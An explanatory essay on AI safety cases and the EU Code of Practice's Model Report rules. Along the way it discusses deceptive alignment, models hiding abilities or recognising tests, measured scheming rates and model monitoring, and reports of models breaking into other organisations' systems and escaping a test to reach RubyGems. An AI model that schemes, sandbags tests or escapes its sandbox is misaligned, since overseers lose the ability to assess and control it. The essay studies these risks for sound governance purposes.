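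The top-level claim covers much more than safety. To support it, a developer has to show that the system does some good, does no unjustified harm and leaves people enough control. The developer also has to show that no group bears the risks without sharing the benefits, and that the system doesn't entrench inequalities. Anthropic made a broadly similar judgement in February 2026, when it weighed the benefits of its work against the risks. Habli and colleagues want the people affected, or representatives such as regulators, to be able to examine and dispute the trade-offs.

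In the system layer, engineers describe the context in which the system will operate and argue that the system is safe both inside and outside that context. They list the hazardous scenarios and turn each one into requirements. In a separate argument, they must justify confidence in the list by explaining how they generated, reviewed and updated the scenarios. Anthropic's claim that its eight pathways were sufficient would belong in that separate argument.

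A medical example from Habli and colleagues shows how a claim about a model fits into an argument about the whole system. The model recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for intensive care patients with sepsis. A sudden change of dose can cause serious harm, so the engineers set a limit of 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute on the change between consecutive doses. Clinicians had exceeded this limit 3% of the time, while the model's recommendations for the same patients exceeded it 35% of the time. The engineers added a penalty for large dose changes to the training objective, adjusted the model's inputs and retrained it, which reduced the figure to 8%.

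That is a big improvement, but 8% is still nearly three times the clinicians' rate. Whether it is safe enough depends on the ward. A doctor who checks every dose or a pump that refuses sudden changes might catch the remaining errors, but a tired doctor who approves whatever the screen shows would not. Because the 8% describes only the model, any conclusion about patients also requires the system layer.

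The fourth layer is for models such as Gemini and Claude, which developers build without a particular use in mind. Its argument resembles the ones the York proposal is meant to improve on, because Habli and colleagues adapted it from the building blocks of Clymer and colleagues. For each capability, the developer argues either that the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk. Habli and colleagues accept that some behaviour, such as hiding abilities during tests, is worrying in any context, and that developers should establish with high confidence that their models don't do it. In the York proposal, though, this argument supports a claim about a system in use rather than replacing that claim.

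They also point out that many claims about capability rely on unstated assumptions about the setting. Google's framework, for example, has described a capability as significantly helping a non-expert to develop a known biological threat. This causes harm only if the non-expert wants to hurt people, has the resources to act on the advice, and has access to the model, and a test of the model doesn't measure any of these.

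### The objection to judging a finished model

Feakins and colleagues call the approach that frontier developers and AISI have taken "alignment safety cases". Their main complaint is that these cases start too late. A developer trains a model, tests it, and argues that it is safe because the tests found nothing unacceptable. An aircraft maker also tests its planes, but its argument that they are safe relies on engineering decisions made throughout the design as well as on the test results.

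The equivalent decisions in AI include what to leave out of the training data and whether to build a model whose reasoning people can't read. A developer who starts the safety case at release can use it to record these decisions but not to change them. Feakins and colleagues want the case to start with development and continue until the developer retires the system.

Advocates of AI safety cases appeal to the use of safety cases in nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues also argue that this appeal works only if AI developers adopt the methods used in those industries, and suggest that developers who don't should call the exercise something else. This is fair, though the precedent lends less authority than it seems to, since Habli and colleagues themselves admit that there is no conclusive evidence that safety cases work.

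Feakins and colleagues also object to the "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues want evaluators to read alongside the safety case, because authorities including the UK Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected risk cases. But risk cases began as a replacement for safety cases, so their rejection doesn't show that the two would work badly together.

The criticism of thresholds is stronger. If a model has learned the wrong goal, it is unclear whether this becomes a hazard only once it could cost billions of dollars, or only if the model is also scheming, and who decides. An engineer would normally record the wrong goal as a hazard first and then assess how bad the results could be. A case that begins with a threshold for catastrophe may never record it.

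Feakins and colleagues make two objections to AISI's main paper on the subject, *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025). They object that it splits the argument into parts, such as a separate safety case for pretraining, although decisions at one stage affect the others. They also object that it implies arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for systems of low capability, whereas they think these arguments matter more as capability rises. Anthropic's contractor gap supports their view, since no test of the model would have found it.

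### Two hazards and three stages

The case study in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* is a safety case template in Goal Structuring Notation. Its top-level claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact in its operational context. The developer has to specify the system, the catastrophic impact and the operational context. The suggested contexts are critical transport infrastructure and public access through an API.

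Below that are two hazards. One is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. The other is the ability to produce material relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. For each hazard, the developer argues that it has sufficient controls at three stages:

| Stage | Deceptive alignment | CBRN capabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
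| Development | Training, for example through debate, that makes the model's written reasoning more faithful | Filtering the training data, then training the model not to reveal what it still learned |
| Deployment | Oversight by another model | Identity checks and tiers of access |
| After deployment | Monitoring for unfaithful reasoning | Monitoring for CBRN-related output |

The sketches that Feakins and colleagues started from are mostly about a single hazard each and one way of dealing with it. One is about controlling a model that may be misaligned, another about safeguards against misuse, and a third about alignment through debate. In the case study, debate is one control among several. The template also puts misalignment and misuse under one claim, adds the stages before and after deployment, and requires the developer to name a setting.

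A safety case that covers several hazards together can reveal side effects that a narrow case would miss. Feakins and colleagues give an example about CBRN risk. The training data is too large to clean completely, so the developer also trains the model on human ratings of its answers, which makes it refuse dangerous requests more often. But this training can also make the model sycophantic, meaning that it tells users what they want to hear. Someone then has to decide whether to accept more sycophancy in return for less help with weapons, and a case about weapons alone would leave the sycophancy out.

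The case study is less of a whole-system argument than it first appears, though. It has a space for the setting, but changing the setting doesn't change anything below it. Identity checks and monitoring of user prompts make sense for a public interface. If the developer wrote "railway signalling" in the space instead, the listed hazards would still be deception and weapons, and would not include a train receiving the wrong signal. The developer could add this hazard because the list is open-ended, but in the BIG argument the hazards come from the setting.

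The two branches also depend on each other, which the diagram doesn't show. Suppose a deceptively aligned model pretends during tests that it knows nothing about nerve agents. The developer would conclude that its data filtering had worked, and the CBRN branch would look sound because the deceptive alignment branch had failed. Placing the hazards side by side also leaves out the case of a malicious person and a scheming model working together.

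Finally, the evidence consists of blanks, as is normal in a template, such as an "X%" decrease in harmful output compared with earlier models. These would be hard to use even when filled in, because most of them measure improvement, while the top-level claim is about the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues mention work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. If a rate just under 1% held in real use, a million tasks could still include almost 10,000 instances of scheming. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the model could do in each instance and who would notice.

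### Reasons to start with a narrow claim

AISI's researchers don't claim that a narrow argument is enough. Habli and colleagues quote the institute as saying that safety cases should cover "more than just the technical system". The disagreement is mostly about where to begin and what to do while nobody knows how to write the rest of the safety case.

Buhl, Hilton and colleagues acknowledge in their summary of the 2025 paper that "we can't yet write full and correct safety cases". Researchers don't know how far they can rely on tests of capability, how well results generalise, or whether future models will fail tests on purpose. In the meantime, AISI proposes writing sketches, which are best guesses at an argument for a particular system, and templates that developers can fill in. AISI hoped that sketches of specific safety methods might become parts of full cases. New threats need this sort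 of focused work, because developers can't include an argument about deliberate failure on tests in a larger case until someone has worked out what that argument would look like.

A narrow claim is also easier to test. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how a developer might argue that a model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk because it lacks the necessary abilities. As AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* explains, the argument has three main steps:

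1. Divide the total cyber risk into risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. One might be an amateur who uses the model to attack critical national infrastructure. Only the easiest need testing, since a model that fails at these will very likely fail at harder ones.
2. Represent each risk model with hacking exercises, and justify the choice with expert opinion or experiments.
3. Run the exercises, and explain why the results are trustworthy.

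A critic can challenge any step. She might describe an easier attack than those listed, show that an exercise is harder than the real thing, or get the model to pass by giving it better tools. AISI says the template had already revealed concrete disagreements. It also says the argument covers only a "subset of relevant safety arguments", and that a full case would address safety culture and staff training as well. AISI is less confident in the argument as a model's scores approach the danger threshold. By then a developer would also need arguments about safeguards, though these would usually still rely on some claims about what the model cannot do.

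Frontier models also have a very large number of uses. Buhl and colleagues say that these open-ended applications make it particularly difficult to predict whether and how the models will cause harm. Ten kinds of user, twenty sets of tools and fifty kinds of task make 10,000 combinations. Nobody can study everything people do with a chatbot in the detail that an engineer can study an intensive care ward. But if a model can't help anyone build a weapon under any conditions, a developer doesn't need to examine that hazard in any of the 10,000 combinations.

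Hilton and colleagues also intend the safety case to help a developer decide whether a system meets the conditions for development and deployment in its safety framework. A team writes the case, a red team tries to break it, and a decision-maker approves it or sends it back. A narrow claim suits this decision well, but the case then has the same scope as the framework. If the framework leaves out honest mistakes, even a perfect safety case will probably leave them out too. Meeting the framework is one condition for a release, and the developer still has to decide whether the release is safe.

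### Joining narrow cases together

If narrow safety cases are building blocks, somebody has to combine them. This is harder than collecting one case for each threat, because cases that are each correct on their own can rest on conflicting assumptions.

A hypothetical company has two safety cases. The misuse case relies on staff reading every conversation that a classifier flags, about 700 a day. The sabotage case relies on staff reading every suspicious code change, about 600 a day. The company has one team, which can review 1,000 items a day. Each case would pass careful scrutiny on its own, but together they require the team to review 1,300 items a day. The team will skip 300 items or rush all of them, so both conclusions rest on a false assumption.

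The cases may also be about different systems, for example if one assumes internet access and the other doesn't. When the cases are in separate documents, nobody will notice this unless they compare the assumptions line by line.

Layered safety cases can be joined, as railway suppliers do by passing written conditions from one layer to the next. The BIG argument is also made of modules, so the York objection to splitting seems too broad. A modular case needs an argument above the modules for how they fit together, and someone responsible for that argument. Narrow AI safety cases have mostly lacked this. Even with a good joining argument, people can only compare assumptions that have been written down, and they won't find a threat that every module omits. Finding such a threat requires someone to start from the setting and look for hazards, as the York engineers recommend.

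### Could a whole-system case ever fail?

A claim that a system is "sufficiently safe" over its whole life is so broad that almost any evidence might seem to fit it. Whether it can be shown to be false depends on the more specific claims that support it. Habli and colleagues describe a satellite that uses a neural network to look for wildfires. The emergency service must detect 95% of the active fires that the satellite captures, locate each within 200 metres, and send a warning within three hours of the fire starting. It may not raise more false alarms than an existing service, which averages 52 a month. The safety case would therefore fail if the system missed one in ten of the captured fires.

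That works because the satellite has only one task. The York papers offer nothing as precise for a general-purpose model. The case study's test is whether controls are "sufficient", but it gives no figure for sufficiency, and the BIG argument leaves the developer to define "unacceptable outcomes". The requirement to argue about safety outside the defined context is also much harder to meet for a general-purpose model. Smoke or a damaged sensor might put the satellite outside its context, but most of what people will ask a chatbot with a short list of intended uses falls outside the chatbot's context.

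There is a real danger that a whole-system case for a chatbot would be long, reasonable and impossible to refute. Feakins and colleagues recognize another form of this danger, "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves what a company was going to do anyway. A narrow case can also become paper safety, but it is short enough for a hostile reader to get through in an afternoon.

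The best protection is probably to specify the setting first. "Claude is safe" may be too vague to test, but a hospital that uses Claude to summarise discharge letters can say how many wrong doses it would tolerate and count them. Buhl and colleagues similarly suggest that developers may have to argue for particular applications, so the two sides are closer here than the tone of the York critique suggests.

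### Who has the information

The hospital also couldn't write the whole case alone, because it doesn't know how the developer trained the model. Feakins and colleagues want evidence about how the training data was filtered, and only the developer has it. The developer couldn't write the whole case alone either, because it doesn't know the hospital's wards.

The model may also change after the hospital has finished assessing it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many applications depend on models that another company maintains and may update without notice. The owner of such an application can't freeze the version it assessed, which engineers would normally expect to be able to do.

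Barrett and colleagues call this a major structural problem for a technology with millions of downstream deployers. They recommend that developers supply component safety cases, as suppliers in other safety-critical markets do. A customer would get an analysis of the model's reliability, along with test results that help it estimate how capable a hostile model might be and design controls to match. The results would apply to an identified configuration, so the customer could tell when an update had made them obsolete. The hospital would still have to write its own case, but it could use the developer's evidence about the model.

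A component case that held in any setting would be more convenient, because customers would not have to reproduce the developer's oversight. A developer could make one by showing that its model is aligned and so won't cause harm wherever people use it, but Barrett and colleagues know of no such case.

Internal deployment looks like the easiest place to try a whole-system case, since one company trains the model, chooses the tools, employs the users and runs the monitoring. Google was in that position when it made its scheming argument, but its paper contained no model of the system. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers obtain models of both the system and the environment it will work in. A company that can't describe its own deployment to reviewers is unlikely to be able to describe its customers' deployments.

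No developer appears to have published a completed whole-system safety case for a deployed frontier model. Habli and colleagues ended their paper by calling for case studies on actual AI systems, but the case study that followed was a template. Lee and colleagues applied their templates to a real system, but one with a specific application, helping a government evaluate tenders. Anthropic's company-wide risk reports come closest in breadth, but they leave out many harms and don't argue that a fixed standard is met.

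*AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the chance that companies will produce such cases for AI that outperforms top human experts below 20% if they build it within four years. It also finds that no company's framework clearly commits to producing them or provides a way to enforce such a commitment.

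## The EU Code of Practice: what a safety justification must cover

Several leading developers have nevertheless signed a European code that asks for something close to a safety case. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most advanced models, meaning large-scale risks that come with the highest capabilities. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a company can do this. Before releasing a model, the company must write a report that explains why the risks are acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

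The Code also ties the justification to a decision, because a company that signs it may develop, sell or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If Nathan Calvin's complaint is right, Anthropic's own policy may no longer oblige it to stop after a bad rating. Anthropic has signed the Code, so the Code's condition still applies, but Anthropic decides for itself which risks are acceptable.

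### Who has to comply

The AI Act binds every company that offers such a model in the EU, and signing the Code is one way to show compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The rules on systemic risk matter to only a few of them, because most AI companies don't make models that advanced. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains these rules. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign. Meta therefore has to show compliance by other means.

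The European Commission has confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, although the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code.

Since enforcement began on 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to models for testing and require safeguards. In serious cases it can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance (Future of Life Institute,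 *Overview of the Code of Practice*). Those models include Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

### What goes into the report

The company sends the AI Office a document called a Model Report, which must cover the following:

| Subject | What the company must provide |
| --- | --- |
| The model | How the company built it, what it can do, and how its versions differ in risk and safeguards |
| Its uses | Past and expected uses, including work on other AI models, and assumptions about how customers will build it into products |
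| The risks | How the company identified and estimated them, with all relevant test results and at least five random samples from each test |
| The decision | Why the risks are acceptable, how large the safety margin is, and how the company decided to go ahead |
| The limits | Reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail |
| The next six months | How the company intends to develop the model further |

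A report like this would have answered many of Barrett and colleagues' questions about Google DeepMind's scheming argument. The company must also compare the risks when safeguards are in place with those when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. A reader can then see how much the conclusion depends on the safeguards.

The company has to find the overall risk acceptable as well as each individual risk. But the Code doesn't explain how to combine risks, and it allows estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "low", which can't be added together.

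The safety margin must allow for later improvements in the model, tests that understate its abilities, and safeguards that someone gets around or switches off. The gap in Anthropic's safeguards for contractor traffic was an example of the last.

The conditions for failure serve the same purpose as the application conditions in a railway safety case, or Anthropic's list for later models. But the Code does not specify how precise they must be. A condition such as "the model becomes much more capable" might satisfy the wording, although nobody could say exactly when it had been met. Companies also have a reason to keep the list short and vague, because they must update the report when a listed condition is met.

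### When the report has to change

A company must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. Besides the listed conditions, the Code's examples include new tools, further training, new uses, serious incidents, near misses, and better test methods that cast doubt on the old results.

| Event | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| First release | The AI Office gets the report by the day of release |
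| A deliberate change to the model that requires an update | The company finishes a full assessment and the update before the change reaches the market |
| Any other event that undermines the justification | "A reasonable amount of time" after the company learns of it |
| No such event, but the model is among the company's most capable on the market | An update at least every six months |
| The company confirms an update | The AI Office gets it within five business days |

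The six-month rule doesn't apply if the model's abilities, tendencies and access haven't changed since the last report, or if the company will release a more capable model within a month. If the AI Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one.

Unlike a railway safety case, the report doesn't need anyone's approval, so a developer can release a model on the day it sends the report to the AI Office. The AI Office can act afterwards, but by then the model may have millions of users.

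### Treating a new model as similar to an old one

A company can skip some of the work if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have gone through the full process or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The company must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to pass three tests:

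- The company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- The company knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies, access or safeguards that is likely to increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

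The comparison applies to one risk at a time, so a model might count as similar for chemical weapons but not for hacking. If it counts as similar for a given risk, the company doesn't need independent outside testers for that risk. If it counts as similar for every risk the company has identified, the company can also stop the six-monthly updates. The company still has to write a Model Report.

A model could pass the benchmark test and still be hard to assess. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, was hard to assess because it recognised tests. The rule about known differences should catch this, but it won't if the company hasn't looked for differences and so doesn't know of any.

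Small increases could also add up. Unlike Anthropic's three-month limit, the Code doesn't require a fixed baseline, so a company may be able to use each approved model as the reference for the next. If each model scored 3% higher than the last and the company called every gain minor, the tenth successor would score 34% higher than the original.

A reference model can also lose its status, for example if someone discovers that it gives dangerous help with weapons. The company then has six months to find another reference model or do the work it skipped. If the discovery undermines the newer model's justification, the company must still update that model's report within a reasonable time, but the outside testing could wait the full six months.

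### A chatbot gets control of a computer

In an invented example, a company releases Wren, a chatbot with no tools, to the public in September. The company's report lists writing and answering questions as the expected uses. In January, the company wants to sell water companies a version of Wren that can operate a computer. Their staff would use it to plan maintenance. The trained network is the same in both versions.

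Under the Code's definitions, versions with different tools can still be versions of one model, so the company updates Wren's existing report. The Code lists both computer access and the new use as examples of reasons for an update, so leaving them off its own list of conditions doesn't exempt the company. It would be hard to argue that neither change is material when the chatbot can now act on a water company's systems. Because this is a deliberate change to a product on sale, the company must finish the new assessment before launch.

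The company doesn't have to repeat work that is still appropriate. Tests of what Wren knows about nerve agents probably still hold, though Wren might now also be able to order ingredients. The company does have to repeat the hacking tests, because the Code requires testers to match the tools and software that the company expects people to use.

The company might try to avoid outside testing by claiming that the new version is similar to the old chatbot. That claim would almost certainly fail for hacking, because access to tools is one of the differences the company has to consider. Benchmarks run without the computer would give the same scores as before, since the network hasn't changed, but they wouldn't measure the effect of that access. The claim might succeed for manipulation, if controlling a computer gives Wren no new way to mislead large numbers of people.

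| What the company must do | What it decides for itself |
| --- | --- |
| Test Wren with computer access | Which tasks represent work at a water company |
| Reconsider the risks | Whether an accidental loss of water supply counts as systemic |
| Judge each risk and the overall risk | How much risk to tolerate, and how wide a margin to leave |
| Look for qualified outside testers where the risk has changed | How much uncertainty to add if it can't find any |
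| Update the report before launch | Whether a later, smaller change is material |

The deadlines would be looser if the company sold the original chatbot to water companies without adding any tools. The use would have changed but the model arguably wouldn't have, so the update would be due only within a reasonable time. The same deadline would apply if a water company connected Wren to its own computers. The developer might not find out for months, and the time allowed for the update would start only when it did. If Wren then caused a serious and irreversible disruption to the water supply, the developer would normally have to report it within two days of learning that Wren was involved.

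### Which risks a company can leave out

Every signatory must consider four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

This is broader than Anthropic's two company-wide reports in 2026, neither of which had a separate threat model for cyberattacks. For these four risks, a company must also define measurable levels based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached.

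Beyond the four mandatory risks, the company must list other possible risks to health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society, but it decides which of them are systemic. A systemic risk has to come specifically from the most advanced capabilities, significantly affect the EU market and be able to spread widely. In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* listed threats to fundamental rights alongside the four mandatory risks, so a company that left those threats out might have to explain why.

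Unintentional errors mostly fall into the optional group. If Wren misreads a screen and shuts off one town's water, no one has attacked anything, and people can still switch Wren off. The Code mentions major accidents, critical infrastructure and unreliable performance, so the company should at least consider such an error. It could reasonably conclude that an outage in one town isn't a systemic problem. That conclusion would be much weaker if three hundred water companies used the same version, because the same failure could affect all of them in the same week.

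### Internal use and what the public can see

The Code defines "use" to include a company's use of its own model. A signatory must therefore assess risks during development and stop if it finds them unacceptable. But it must do a full assessment and write a report only for a model it puts on the market. Before that, lighter tests at chosen points are enough. Anthropic's Model 2, which the company didn't plan to release, would apparently need no report of its own unless it counted as a version of a released model.

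The Commission told Tech Policy Press that the Act's obligations run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). But the legal researcher Gianmarco Gori told Soares that experts disagree about how far the AI Office's powers extend before a model's release, since the Act is mainly a product law. Lawyers who spoke about the security-test incidents argued that the Act's research exemption covers testing (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

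The AI Office gets the full report, without redactions unless national security law requires them. A company must publish a summary only if and as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can remove commercially sensitive information. It doesn't need to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe. The summary has to describe the results and safeguards in general terms, but the Code doesn't require it to include the conditions under which the justification would fail. An outsider who learns that Wren now controls computers might have no way to tell whether the company had listed this as one of those conditions.

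American state laws put more weight on publication. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both require large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). SB 53 also requires a public report with each new frontier model, in which large developers summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. One framework can probably serve for both Europe and the US, and METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) draws on both the Code and SB 53. But in Europe the regulator sees more of the argument for a particular model than the public does.

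### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if these don't settle its concerns. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk. The requests covered security, outside testing and how companies monitor the use of their models.

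OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests after their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. This is some evidence that the AI Office reads what it gets and asks for more. It doesn't show whether the companies' Model Reports were inadequate, because nobody has said which documents the companies handed over.

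Incident reporting has worked unevenly. OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in at Hugging Face, but filed no formal report on an earlier incident in May, in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public store of software packages. The Commission confirmed this to the news site Euractiv, whose article *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. A serious incident or near miss is also one of the reasons to update a Model Report.

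The Commission is also still working out what parts of the Code mean. In October 2026, fifteen months after the Code came out, its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* tried to clarify how companies should divide responsibility for managing risk. The AI Office has few people for this work. About 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety in June, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. They may have to read a long technical report for every major release, and the model can already be on sale when the report arrives.
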